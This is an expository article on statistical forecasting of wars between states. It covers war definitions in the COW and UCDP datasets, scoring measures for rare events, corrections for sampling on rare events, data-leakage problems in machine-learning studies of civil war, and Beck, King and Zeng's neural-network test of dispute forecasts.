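# Forecasting Wars Between States: Models, Track Records and Limits

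## What counts as a war between states, and how forecasts of it are tested

A forecast of war between states is an estimate of how likely two or more governments are to send their armed forces to fight each other on a large scale. Political scientists make these estimates with statistical models built on two centuries of wars. Analysts and participants in forecasting contests and betting markets rely mostly on judgement. Anyone relying on a forecast has to know which event it refers to and how its maker tested the method.

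Researchers wanted to forecast war from early in its quantitative study. The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson listed more than 300 wars fought between 1820 and 1949, and the political scientist J. David Singer founded the Correlates of War project (COW) at the University of Michigan in 1963 (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*). Ten years later Singer called prediction "the number one task of peace research". Hegre, Metternich and colleagues (2017), who quote him in *Being Policy Relevant in Peace Research means Forecasting*, think the field then lacked both the theories and the data to do it. Researchers mostly dropped the aim, and work on failing states later helped to revive it. Singer's project did give forecasters a list of wars and a rule for what belongs on it.

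### Two rules for counting a war

Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War* defines an interstate war as sustained combat between the organized armed forces of recognized states that kills at least 1,000 military personnel, across all the states involved, within twelve months. The total includes deaths from wounds and from disease in the war zone, but not civilian deaths. A state counts as a participant if it loses 100 people or commits 1,000 troops to active combat. The same count of military battle deaths is the usual measure of a war's severity, meaning its size.

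The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research group whose records begin in 1946, uses a lower threshold. The *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) defines an armed conflict as a clash over government or territory, with a government on at least one side, that causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. A conflict that causes at least 1,000 such deaths in a year is a war. Because UCDP counts deaths by calendar year, fighting that kills 30 people between November and February does not qualify as a conflict if neither year's total reaches 25. Our World in Data notes that death counts built on the UCDP data also include civilians killed in the fighting.

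The twelve days of fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025 show why it matters whether civilian deaths are counted. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported a count by the Human Rights Activists group of 1,190 dead in Iran, including 436 civilians and 435 members of the security forces. The other 319 were unclassified. In Israel, Iranian missiles killed at least 28 people, all but one of them civilians, according to ACLED, an organisation that tracks conflict events. The combined toll is 1,218, which is above the threshold for a war. Counting only soldiers gives 436 deaths, or 755 if all the unclassified dead were soldiers, so the fighting was not a war under the COW rule. (COW has not classified the conflict, since its list of interstate wars stops in 2007.) A forecaster who had put the chance of an Iran–Israel war in 2025 at 80 per cent would score well if civilian deaths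 were counted but badly under the COW rule.

Even under a single rule, it can be unclear whether a conflict counts as a war, because death counts are estimates. Sarkees warns that sources on the same war can differ by a factor of two or three, and that governments have reasons to understate or overstate the figures. Where only casualty totals exist, COW's coders assume three wounded for every soldier killed. The Falklands War of 1982 is very close to COW's threshold of 1,000 deaths. COW has 746 Argentine dead, while Argentina's official list of 1998 has 649 names, and most sources put the British dead at 255, according to Zuljan (2019), in *Falkland Islands War 1982*. The total is therefore either 1,001 or 904, and only the higher figure meets the threshold.

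Reiter, Stam and Horowitz (2016), in *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007*, applied COW's own criteria to the 95 wars on its list and concluded that more than 30 per cent needed a correction to at least one basic fact: who took part, who started it, how it ended, or whether the war existed at all. *A deeper look at interstate war data* introduces a later dataset that extends the list to 2013 and adds wars with as few as 500 battle deaths. Forecasters can use it to check whether a result depends on the battle-death threshold. Judging by published forecasts, few do, though the check takes little effort.

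### How many wars, and how many disputes

Ninety-five wars between states began from 1816 to 2007, or about one every two years. Recent figures are higher, though they use the lower Uppsala threshold. There were two interstate conflicts in 2023 and eight in 2025, the most since records began in 1946, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026). The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025. Uppsala also counted thirteen wars that year, but that number covers conflicts of every kind, most of them inside one country.

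Bartlett (2026), in *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII*, names the eight:

- Russia and Ukraine
- Iran and Israel
- India and Pakistan
- Thailand and Cambodia
- Afghanistan and Pakistan
- Israel and Syria
- Israel and Yemen
- the United States and Britain against Yemen's Houthis

The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI counted six pairs for the same year. Its *Global trends in armed conflict* includes the first five pairs on that list, omits the last three, and adds the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda. Part of the difference is probably because Uppsala defines a government as whoever controls the capital. The Houthis hold Yemen's capital, so Uppsala counts fighting them as fighting Yemen.

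Even eight conflicts a year gives a statistical model little data, and 95 wars in two centuries gives it less. Most researchers therefore forecast militarized interstate disputes, which are more common. A dispute is a threat, display or use of force by one state against another. COW's list of disputes has well over 2,000 entries since 1816, very roughly twenty for each war. According to the notes to Correlates of War's *COW War Data, 1816–2007*, every war in the project's pair-by-pair data belongs to a dispute, but most disputes never become wars.

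Even a good forecast of disputes is only part of a forecast of war, because the chance of war is the chance of a dispute multiplied by the chance that the dispute escalates. A condition that doubles the number of disputes and halves the share that escalate leaves the chance of war unchanged, but it will look like a strong warning sign in a model of disputes.

Researchers at the University of Alabama, who have recoded the dispute data, advise against trying to close the gap by keeping only disputes in which somebody died. That threshold would exclude the Cuban Missile Crisis, which could have ended in nuclear war, and keep many of the more than 270 confrontations with between 1 and 25 deaths, most of which carried far less risk of escalation. Because the number of deaths is a poor guide to how close two states came to war, a forecaster who trains a model on disputes has to accept a target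 that includes both near-catastrophes and minor incidents involving fishing boats.

### What a forecaster has to fix first

Besides defining war, a forecaster has to decide whether to predict onset (the start of a new war) or whether a war is under way. In December 2024 it was easy to predict that Russia and Ukraine would still be fighting in 2025, and a model that scores well because of such cases is of little use as a warning of new wars.

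Datasets need separate rules for deciding when a war starts. COW records a new war if fighting resumes after stopping for more than a year, and a break in the same war if a truce lasts more than thirty days but less than a year. Wars can also change type. COW dates the Vietnam War from 1960 as a civil war and from 1965 as an interstate war, so a model of interstate onset has to predict a war starting in 1965, five years after the fighting began.

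Forecasts can cover the whole world (will any new interstate war start next year?), one country, or one pair of states. Most of the research uses the dyad-year, which is one pair of states observed for one year. With *n* states there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528. If one of these pairs went to war every second year, there would be one onset in about 37,000 dyad-years. The true historical rate is higher, because there used to be fewer states and big wars involve many pairs at once, but the rarity of onsets still explains much of the difficulty of forecasting them.

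Most of those pairs, such as Bolivia and Laos, have no quarrel and no means of fighting each other. Many researchers therefore keep only "politically relevant" pairs, usually defined as neighbours plus any pair that includes a major power. If the major powers are the five permanent members of the Security Council, they account for 950 pairs and neighbours add a few hundred, so the filter removes more than nine-tenths of the data.

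Restricting the sample to pairs of states that share a border or include a major power also removes some wars. Iran and Israel meet neither condition, and nor do Israel and Yemen, so the restricted sample would have left out two of the eight conflicts between states that Uppsala recorded for 2025. Keeping every pair avoids this problem but adds thousands of easy cases that make any model look accurate. Results from the two kinds of sample are not comparable.

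The last choice is the horizon. If the chance of onset is *p* in each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one onset within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Ward and colleagues give an example from civil war, in which a model put Nigeria's chance of a new war in 2000 at 15 per cent. By 2004, with no onset in between, the cumulative chance had reached 54 per cent. Two forecasters who agree about a pair of states can therefore publish probabilities that far apart if one is forecasting the next year and the other the next five.

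### From fitting the past to forecasting the future

When researchers write that a model "predicts" war, they may mean any of four things. The weakest is in-sample fit, where they estimate the model on all the cases and then check its probabilities against those same cases. A close fit shows that certain conditions went together with war in the past, but not that they will do so again, because a model with enough variables will also fit coincidences in the data, and a record of 95 wars contains many. Statistical significance does not help much because, as Hegre and colleagues point out, it is not a property of predictions.

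A random hold-out is harder to pass. The researcher fits the model to a random portion of the dyad-years and scores it on the rest, which exposes a model that has only fitted noise. But dyad-years are not independent. Wars last for years and involve many pairs of states, so Germany's war with Britain may be in the fitting data and Germany's war with France in the test data. The model then passes partly because the researcher fitted it to the same war.

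Splitting the data by date prevents that leak. The researcher fits the model to the years before a cutoff and scores it on the years after, which tests whether the pattern holds in a later period. Ward and colleagues ran this test on another civil war example, James Fearon and David Laitin's model of civil war onset. It was one of the most cited in the field, with data up to 1999 and many statistically significant variables. Ward and colleagues used it to compute each country's cumulative chance of a new civil war from 2000 to 2009, a period with 33 onsets. Treating anything above 50 per cent as a warning caught 2 of the 33, with no false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 10 per cent caught 15, with 256 false alarms. (Their running text gives 18 and 244, but their other tables agree with 15 and 256.) Fearon and Laitin meant the model to explain civil wars, not forecast them, so this isn't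 a criticism of their work, but it shows that a model with many statistically significant variables can still forecast the next decade poorly.

Testing a model on later years is still an imperfect check, because the researcher already knows how those years turned out. Someone who tries twenty models and reports the one that does best on the held-out decade has indirectly fitted the model to that decade too. Ward and colleagues call this "second-order over-fitting" and find it most likely with few cases, many variables and short time series, conditions that are typical of research on interstate war.

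The data can also make a model look more accurate than it would have been in real use. A test run today uses figures that coders have had years to complete and correct, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Figures are also published long after the events they cover. By early June 2026 the United States and Israel had carried out at least 3,145 attacks in a new war with Iran, according to the ACLED count in Newsweek's *100 Days of Iran War* (2026), but the newest Uppsala figures ended with 2025.

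Only a prospective forecast, recorded before anyone knows the outcome, avoids both problems, because neither hindsight nor corrected data can affect it. But testing such forecasts takes a long time. At the historical rate of one new war every two years, a forecaster would wait about forty years to be tested on twenty wars. A shorter test has to use either fewer wars or lesser events, such as disputes and conflicts with 25 deaths. If it uses lesser events, the forecaster has to argue again that skill at predicting them carries over to wars.

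## Scoring forecasts of an event that almost never happens

Most scores that work well for common events mislead when the event is rare. Suppose a researcher tests a model on 10,000 dyad-years, in ten of which a war began. The model has 80 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, so it flags eight of the ten wars but also about 500 of the 9,990 peaceful dyad-years.

| | War began | No war |
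|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,490 |

Several standard measures can be calculated from such a table, as Cranmer and Desmarais (2016) explain in *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* Recall is the hits divided by all the wars (8/10). The false-alarm rate is the false alarms divided by all the peaceful cases (500/9,990). Precision is the hits divided by all the cases flagged (8/508), or 1.6 per cent, which means the model raises more than 60 false alarms for each war it correctly forecasts.

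### Accuracy and the mix of cases

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the forecast got right. Here it is (8 + 9,490)/10,000, or 95 per cent. Always predicting no war would score 99.9 per cent but be useless. In a real civil war dataset with 115 onsets in 7,140 country-years, predicting no onsets is right 98.4 per cent of the time, as Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues (2018) note in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*.

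Precision has a different weakness, because it depends on the share of wars in the test. Suppose the researcher tests the same model on 1,000 wars and 1,000 peaceful cases. It gets 800 hits and 50 false alarms, so its precision is 94 per cent. The model is no better than before. Its precision is higher because peaceful cases, the only possible source of false alarms, have gone from 99.9 per cent of the test to half of it. Some published tests use balanced sets like this, including one in a study from The Hague, and their precision greatly overstates how often real warnings would be right.

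The likelihood ratio avoids this problem because it is the same in both tests. It is recall divided by the false-alarm rate, or 0.80/0.05 = 16. A forecaster multiplies the odds of war before the warning by this ratio. In the original test those odds are 1 to 999, so a warning raises them to 16 to 999, which is again a 1.6 per cent chance. If the forecaster already had good reason to put one pair of states at 5 per cent (odds of 1 to 19), the same warning would raise the chance to 46 per cent. This calculation is valid only if the warning adds new information. If the 5 per cent already reflects the troop movements that triggered the warning, multiplying by 16 counts them twice. A ratio of 16 also sounds more alarming than it is when quoted alone, because a chance of war that was tiny before the warning is still small after it.

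### Scores for rankings and probabilities

Most models produce a probability for each case, and the user chooses the threshold for a warning. A lower threshold catches more wars but raises more false alarms. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen onset above a randomly chosen peaceful case.

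The example has only two levels, flagged and not flagged, so the ROC area is easy to calculate. The chance that the war is flagged and the peaceful case is not is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. The two cases tie 23 per cent of the time, and each tie counts as half, which adds 0.115. The ROC area is therefore 0.875, which looks high even though 98 per cent of the model's warnings are wrong.

Adding easy cases can raise the ROC area further. If the researcher adds 10,000 dyad-years of pairs like Bolivia and Laos, and the model flags none of them, the false-alarm rate halves to 2.5 per cent and the ROC area rises to 0.89. The model still gives the same 508 warnings, including the same eight wars. Cranmer and Desmarais object to the ROC area for this reason, but they overstate the problem when they write that a model that never predicts war would do well on it. Such a model has high accuracy, but it ranks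 every case the same, so its ROC area is 0.5.

They prefer the precision-recall area, which averages precision over all levels of recall. In the example, precision is 1.6 per cent for the first 80 per cent of the wars and falls to the base rate of 0.1 per cent once the threshold is low enough to catch the rest. The area is about 0.8 × 0.016 + 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.013, compared with 0.001 for guessing. In real tests, Cranmer and Desmarais' models of conflict between states had a ROC area of about 0.9 but a precision-recall area of about 0.07. Because guessing scores the base rate, a precision-recall area means little unless the reader knows how common the event was in the test. A score of 0.013 is thirteen times the score for guessing here, but it would be worse than guessing in a sample where 2 per cent of cases are wars.

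Both areas depend only on the order of the cases. If a modeller multiplied every probability by ten, neither area would change, although the forecasts would now be ten times too high. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, does reflect such errors. Forecasting the base rate of 0.1 per cent for every case gives a Brier score of 0.000999, and forecasting zero gives 0.001. Both look almost perfect, since 0 is the best possible score and 1 is the worst. Researchers therefore report skill, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's score to the base-rate score.

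Suppose the model assigns each group its true frequency of war, 1.6 per cent for the flagged cases and 0.02 per cent for the rest. Its Brier score is then 0.000987 and its skill is 1.2 per cent. The skill is this low, even though the model catches eight wars in ten, because 500 of the 508 flagged cases stayed peaceful and a calibrated forecast for that group has to stay close to zero. If the modeller treated each warning as a certainty, the Brier score would rise to 0.05, about fifty times the score from forecasting the base rate. Forecasting zero for every case, the opposite mistake, scores almost the same as the base rate.

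The next table compares the model's scores in the two tests. The Brier score for the balanced set assumes that the modeller has adjusted the probabilities to suit that set.

| Measure | 10 wars in 10,000 | Half wars, half peace | No skill, 10 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 87.5% | 99.9% ("never war") |
| Precision | 1.6% | 94% | 0.1% (random flags) |
| Likelihood ratio | 16 | 16 | 1 |
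| ROC area | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Precision-recall area | 0.013 | 0.85 | 0.001 |
| Brier skill | 1.2% | 58% | 0 |

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and it helps to look at them separately. Forecasting 0.1 per cent for every pair of states is perfectly calibrated, because one case in a thousand does end in war, but it has no discrimination, because India and Pakistan get the same number as Bolivia and Laos. A model can also rank the pairs well but give probabilities that are all far too high. Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination, because rescaling the probabilities can correct their level but doesn't improve the ranking.

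Checking calibration requires many events. If 508 cases each have a 1.6 per cent chance of war, the expected number of wars is eight, but anything from three to fourteen would be unsurprising. A test of this size could not distinguish a calibrated model from one whose probabilities were 50 per cent too high.

### Building a model from very few wars

Rarity also causes problems earlier, when researchers fit the model. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe a dataset of 303,814 dyad-years since the Second World War, of which 1,042 were at war. Researchers had gathered enormous numbers of cases because they feared having too few wars, and so could collect only a few crude variables for each case.

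King and Zeng propose keeping every war and only a random sample of the peaceful cases. A war adds more information to the model than a peaceful case does, and each extra peaceful case adds less once peaceful cases outnumber wars. If peaceful cases cost money to code, King and Zeng see little reason to collect more than two to five per war. They estimate that this saves up to 99 per cent of the variable costs of data collection. Researchers can spend the savings on better measures, such as measures of what leaders believed about each other.

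A sample like this makes war look far too common, so the researcher has to correct the result. Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, adds a constant called the intercept to a weighted sum of the predictors, and the total is the natural logarithm of the odds of war. Dropping peaceful cases at random multiplies the odds by the same factor for every pair of states. The weights on the predictors stay right and only the intercept is off. The corrected intercept is

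β₀ = b₀ − ln[ ((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ)) ]

where b₀ is the intercept from the sample, τ is the share of wars in the full population and ȳ is their share in the sample.

In the example, the researcher keeps all ten wars and draws 40 of the 9,990 peaceful cases. The model flags eight of the wars and two of the peaceful cases, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. In this sample of 50, a flagged case has an 80 per cent chance of war, or log-odds of ln 4 = 1.39. With τ = 0.001 and ȳ = 0.2, the correction is ln(999 × 0.25) = 5.52. Subtracting it gives −4.13, which converts to a probability of 1.6 per cent, the same as the probability calculated from all 10,000 cases.

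Real samples vary by chance. If the 40 happened to include four flagged peaceful cases instead of two, the corrected estimate would be 0.8 per cent. King and Zeng suggest starting with equal numbers of wars and peaceful cases, then adding peaceful ones until the confidence intervals are narrow enough. When collecting peaceful cases takes no extra work or money, they advise using as many as possible.

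The draw also has to be random. If the sample includes only politically relevant pairs, adjusting the intercept cannot make the model's forecasts valid for all pairs.

An alternative is to weight each war by τ/ȳ and each peaceful case by (1 − τ)/(1 − ȳ), here 0.005 and about 1.25. Weighting works better when the model has the wrong form, as models of war surely do, but King and Zeng warn that the usual standard errors are badly wrong with weighting.

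They also found that logistic regression tends to put the probability of rare events too low, even in full datasets. A handful of recorded wars will probably not include those that break out under the least warlike conditions, so the fitted model draws the line between war and peace too close to the recorded wars. For a simplified model, they put the error in the intercept at roughly (π − 0.5)/(nπ(1 − π)), where n is the number of cases and π the average probability. Ten wars in 10,000 cases give an error of −0.05, which makes each probability about 5 per cent too low in relative terms (for example, 1.5 per cent where it should be 1.6).

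Since nπ is the number of wars, the error is close to −1 divided by twice that number, however many peaceful cases there are. Allison (2012) similarly argues in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* that 20 events in 1,000 cases are a problem, while 2,000 in 100,000 are fine, although the rate is the same. King and Zeng also offer a correction for this bias. *Analyzing Rare Events with Logistic Regression* cites later results in which it overshoots somewhat in samples under 200, and recommends penalized likelihood instead. The choice between them matters far less to a forecaster than the correction for sampling, without which the example's 1.6 per cent would appear as 80 per cent.

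### Balanced training, real proportions in the test

Many machine-learning methods have no intercept to correct, but they have the same difficulty with rare events. An algorithm that minimises its total number of errors will soon predict peace in every case. Modellers avoid this either by undersampling, which discards most of the peaceful cases before training, or by weighted training, which keeps all the cases but counts a missed war as, say, 100 errors. Both methods make the algorithm predict war more often, and its probabilities come out too high. The modeller can correct them by dividing the odds by the same factor as in King and Zeng's formula (about 250 in the sample of 50), provided the probabilities were accurate for the altered data.

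Forecasters can also leave the weighting of missed wars against false alarms until after training. If missing a war is C times as bad as a false alarm, acting is worthwhile whenever the probability of war is above 1/(1 + C). When C is 100, the threshold is about 1 per cent, so the example's 1.6 per cent warnings are worth acting on. When C is 20, the threshold rises to about 4.8 per cent and they are not. This approach lets the forecaster publish one undistorted probability and leaves each government to choose its own value of C.

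Only the training data should be rebalanced. In *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About it*, Neunhoeffer and Sternberg tested what happens when the test data are rebalanced too. They generated 2,000 cases, 5 per cent of them events, with 90 predictors unrelated to the outcome. No method can beat guessing on such data, so the true ROC area is 0.5 and the precision-recall area 0.05. They then used cross-validation, which in this study meant splitting the data into ten parts, training on nine, testing on the tenth and repeating until each part had been tested.

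Splitting the data first and undersampling only the training parts gave scores close to the truth. Undersampling before the split balanced the test parts too, and made every score too high. Scoring the tuned model on its own training data also gave results that were far too high. In both cases a model with no predictive power appeared to have some.

### How little ten wars can show

Even with the right proportions and the right measure, a test on only ten wars gives an imprecise estimate of recall. Eight hits in ten give an estimate of 80 per cent, with an exact 95 per cent confidence interval from 44 to 97 per cent. A model that catches fewer than half of all wars in the long run could, with luck, have produced this result. The 9,990 peaceful cases give a much more precise estimate of the false-alarm rate, between 4.6 and 5.4 per cent. Almost all the uncertainty in the likelihood ratio therefore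 comes from the small number of wars, and the ratio could be anywhere from about 9 to 19.

Dyad-years from the same war are not independent, so if four of the ten onsets belong to one coalition war, the true intervals are wider. Narrowing the interval on recall to plus or minus five percentage points would take about 250 independent wars, or five centuries of testing at the historical rate.

Comparing two models is harder still. Suppose a second model catches six of the ten wars, all among the eight that the first model caught. The models differ on two wars, and if they were equally good, one model or the other would catch both of those wars half the time by chance.

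Published studies often leave this uncertainty out. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, examined twelve papers that forecast civil wars and shared their code and data. Nine gave no significance test or margin of error when they compared models. One of the twelve tested its model on just 11 onsets and reported a ROC area of 0.85. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95 per cent interval of 0.66 to 0.95 and found that the model was not significantly better than any of the four it was meant to beat.

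### The random-forest study and data leakage

The best-documented case of a test going wrong also comes from research on civil war, since nobody seems to have audited models of interstate war in the same way. Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues compared three versions of logistic regression with a random forest in *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset* (2016). A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data. They reported that the random forest had a ROC area of 0.91 and that, on new data, it correctly predicted nine of twenty civil war onsets, while the logistic models predicted none. Other researchers soon cited the study as evidence that machine learning was the better tool.

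Neunhoeffer and Sternberg then checked the paper against its posted code. They found that the code drew 737 probabilities at random from the model's results on its own training data and matched them with the new cases, instead of forecasting those cases. They then trained the model on 1945 to 1989 and tested it on 1990 to 2000. The precision-recall area was 0.43 on the training data, which they believed the original study had used for scoring, and 0.07 on the later years. In a comment on the study, Wang (2018) found that a published figure implied a ROC area of 0.97. The correct value was 0.91, as the text stated.

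Muchlinski and colleagues accepted both corrections but stood by their conclusions. They said that they had run a genuine test on new data, that a team member had posted the wrong files, and that they had since lost part of the originals. A reconstruction gave very similar results. They also objected to splitting the data at 1989, because the end of the Cold War sharply changed the pattern of civil wars. That change may well explain some of the fall to 0.07, but it is a weak defence of a forecasting method, since forecasters cannot choose when such breaks come. They also cited in support a second study, by Colaresi and Mahmood, which had split the data at 1989 and reached similar conclusions.

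Kapoor and Narayanan's audit undercut that support. They looked for data leakage, which is any link between the predictors and the outcome that comes from how researchers collected or prepared the data and won't exist in a real forecast. They found it in four of the twelve papers, the only four that claimed complex machine-learning models were better than logistic regression. All four had appeared in leading journals.

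In the random-forest study, the leak came from filling in missing values for the training and test data together. This method, called imputation, estimates missing values from the rest of the dataset. When that includes the test cases, information about them reaches the training data. If the software also uses the outcome column, a missing growth figure for a country that went to war gets a value typical of countries at war, and the model can infer the outcome from that value. Colaresi and Mahmood had wrongly reused an imputed dataset, and so had Wang, whose comment had corrected the original paper. The fourth paper used predictors that were stand-ins for civil war itself.

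Once Kapoor and Narayanan fixed the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In Wang's paper, the advantage in area under the ROC curve shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. The logistic models were decades old and not designed for forecasting.

A model of interstate war can leak in the same ways. Trade between two states is a common predictor, and the figures usually cover whole calendar years. If war breaks out in March, trade for that year collapses because of the war, and a model that uses the same year's figure will appear to predict the war from data that already reflect it. Using the previous year's trade prevents this leak.

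## The neural network test of 2000 and the dispute over it

Researchers who study wars between states were arguing about machine learning and logistic regression long before the random-forest study. The argument began with *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict*, in which Beck, King and Zeng (2000) fitted a neural network to disputes from 1947 to 1985 and tested it on the next four years. They complained that results in the field changed from one article to the next. They also said they knew of no legitimate statistical model of annual data that had ever put the chance of a conflict between states above 50 per cent. The paper won the Gosnell Prize for political methodology and set the pattern for later out-of-sample work on interstate conflict.

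Philip Schrodt had already trained a neural network in 1991 to predict the outcomes of conflicts between states. To keep it from always predicting the most common outcome, he duplicated the rarer cases in the training data. According to Lagazio and Russett's *A Neural Network Analysis of Militarized Disputes, 1885–1992*, this improved the fit but made the network worse at classifying new cases.

### A conjecture about dangerous pairs

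Beck and colleagues conjectured that the findings were so unstable because the causes of conflict have almost no effect on most pairs of states, but a large and stable effect on the few pairs already at high risk. Swaziland and St Lucia have essentially no chance of going to war, so if one of them became slightly less democratic, the change in risk would be too small to measure. But if Iran and Iraq became slightly more democratic, their chance of war might drop sharply. Similarly, in a survey of a rare disease, the average benefit of a healthy lifestyle looks tiny because hardly anyone gets the disease, even if the benefit is large for people at high risk.

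A model that assumes a variable has the same effect on every pair of states estimates roughly the average of thousands of effects near zero and a few large ones. That would explain why most published effects were small, and why adding or dropping a few pairs could change the results. It would also explain why studies consistently found effects for a shared border and the time since the last war, whose effects on dangerous pairs are large enough to show up in the average.

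But poor data would also produce small, unstable estimates, and Beck and colleagues name this as the main rival explanation. Forecasting can distinguish the two explanations, because if the data were mostly noise, a flexible model would fit the noise and then predict later years badly.

### From one curve to twenty-five

The field's standard model was logistic regression, or logit. For a dispute, the log-odds are

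z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₇x₇

and an S-shaped curve converts them into a probability:

π = Λ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Beck and colleagues used seven predictors, all common in earlier studies:

- whether the two states share a border, or nearly do
- whether they are allies
- how similar their alliances with other states are
- how unequal their military capabilities are
- the democracy score of one state, from −10 to 10
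- the democracy score of the other
- the number of years since their last dispute

The neural network used the same seven. It computes 25 different weighted sums of them, puts each through its own S-shaped curve, adds up the results with a further set of weights and puts the total through the curve once more:

π = Λ(γ₀ + γ₁Λ(z₁) + γ₂Λ(z₂) + … + γ₂₅Λ(z₂₅))

Even a single inner curve is enough to show what this adds. Suppose that each predictor is simply 1 for yes and 0 for no, and that

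z₁ = −6 + 4(border) + 4(recent dispute) − 4(both democratic)

with π = Λ(−4 + 5Λ(z₁)). Two neighbours with a recent dispute have a 60 per cent chance of another, and if both are democracies the chance falls to 3 per cent. For two distant states with no recent dispute, the chance is 1.8 per cent whether or not they are democracies. A logit cannot reproduce this unless the researcher adds a special term for the combination, because its weights multiply the odds by the same factor for every pair. If democracy divides the odds by 45 for the neighbours, as it does here, it must also divide them by 45 for the distant pair, whose chance would fall to 0.04 per cent.

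Beck and colleagues go too far in describing the effects of predictors in a logit as nearly constant across pairs. A small change in a predictor changes the probability of conflict, π, by βπ(1 − π) per unit, where β is the predictor's coefficient. This effect is about 900 times as large for a pair with a 10 per cent chance of conflict as for a pair with a 0.01 per cent chance. Every logit therefore includes a weak version of their conjecture. The network also lets the factor that multiplies the odds differ from pair to pair, so the same change in a predictor can raise the odds of conflict for one pair and lower them for another.

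The neural network has 226 weights to estimate instead of eight. The data for 1947 to 1985 contained 892 disputes, or about four per weight, which would normally create a risk of overfitting. Beck and colleagues guarded against it with a Bayesian method that assumes every weight is close to zero unless the data strongly support a larger value. To choose the number of curves, they split the years up to 1985 at random and tried between 5 and 50 curves. The forecasts stopped improving at about 25. Any leakage from the random splits was confined to those years, because they did not look at the data from 1986 onward until they had settled on the model.

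### The forecasts for 1986 to 1989

The full dataset has 23,529 dyad-years from 1947 to 1989, with 976 dispute onsets (4.1 per cent). It covers only politically relevant pairs and leaves out major powers in regions where they had little interest, such as China in Latin America. Beck and colleagues counted a forecast of conflict whenever a model's probability reached 0.5. The logit's probabilities never reached that level, so it flagged none of the 84 onsets from 1986 to 1989. The network flagged 16.7 per cent of them and correctly classified 99.42 per cent of the peaceful cases.

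Their percentages for each year convert into whole numbers of cases:

| Year | Disputes | Flagged by the network | Peaceful cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 27 | 5 | 584 | 1 |
| 1987 | 28 | 4 | 587 | 6 |
| 1988 | 13 | 3 | 609 | 4 |
| 1989 | 16 | 2 | 618 | 3 |
| Total | 84 | 14 | 2,398 | 14 |

The network had 14 hits and 14 false alarms, a precision of one half. Its likelihood ratio was about 29, so a prediction of a dispute raised the probability of one from the base rate of 3.4 per cent to about 50 per cent. Few forecasts of such rare events do as well. The logit and the network nevertheless have the same accuracy, 96.6 per cent, because the network's false alarms cancelled out its hits.

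These counts are small, so the estimates are imprecise. If the cases were independent, the 95 per cent interval would be about 10 to 26 per cent for recall and 31 to 69 per cent for precision. Beck and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that recall was steady across the four years, at between 12.5 and 23.1 per cent, but one more hit in 1988 would have raised that year's recall by nearly eight percentage points.

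The network did better on the years used to fit it, where it caught 25.3 per cent of disputes. Precision fell from about 73 per cent in those years to 50 per cent in the test. Beck and colleagues attributed the drop in recall to slight overfitting or to a change in the world after 1985. The network's highest probabilities were too high. Every flagged case had a probability of at least 50 per cent and some must have had more, so more than half of the flagged cases should have ended in disputes. With only 28 cases the shortfall could be chance, but Beck and colleagues also noticed the overestimate when they compared probabilities with outcomes across the whole range.

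The four test years also directly followed the fitting data and ended with the Cold War, so the test did not involve forecasting across the kind of break that Muchlinski and colleagues blamed for poor results on civil war. Nor were the forecasts made four years ahead. One predictor counts the years since the last dispute, so the forecast for 1989 used information about events up to 1988.

The 84 onsets were also disputes, not wars. Beck and colleagues sometimes overlook this, as when they mention the benefits of "knowing ahead of time when a war will occur". There were very roughly twenty disputes for each war, so a flagged pair had about a 2.5 per cent chance of going to war that year, assuming that its disputes escalated as often as those of other pairs. That estimate is useful, but it is far below the even chance that the precision figure suggests.

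### What the network relied on

Beck and colleagues found effects in the network that fit their conjecture. They estimated each predictor's effect with the other predictors held at values typical of disputes, and again with them held at values typical of peace. At the dispute values, the network gave a pair of states that had been in a dispute the year before an almost 80 per cent chance of another, while the logit gave less than 25 per cent. The network's figure fell close to zero after about a decade of peace. Many of its confident warnings were therefore probably about pairs that had clashed very recently. A government would already be watching most of those pairs, so these warnings are less useful than the same number of correct warnings about pairs with no recent dispute.

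Democracy made no difference in the peaceful setting, but it changed the chance of a dispute by up to 40 percentage points in the dangerous one. Its pacifying effect was strongest when both states were very democratic. Disputes were most likely between two states with middling democracy scores, although there were few such pairs and the estimates for them are much less certain. As one state's military advantage grew, the chance of a dispute first rose and then fell. Some game-theoretic work had predicted this pattern, but a plain logit cannot show it because increasing a predictor can only raise the probability throughout its range or only lower it.

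### The 0.5 threshold

The main comparison, 14 disputes against none, depends heavily on the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 suits a user who considers a missed dispute as bad as a false alarm, which few governments would. It also ignores any differences between forecasts below 0.5. Beck and colleagues give the example of 1,000 pairs of states that each have a 10 per cent chance of war. A perfectly calibrated model would flag none of them, although about 100 would fight.

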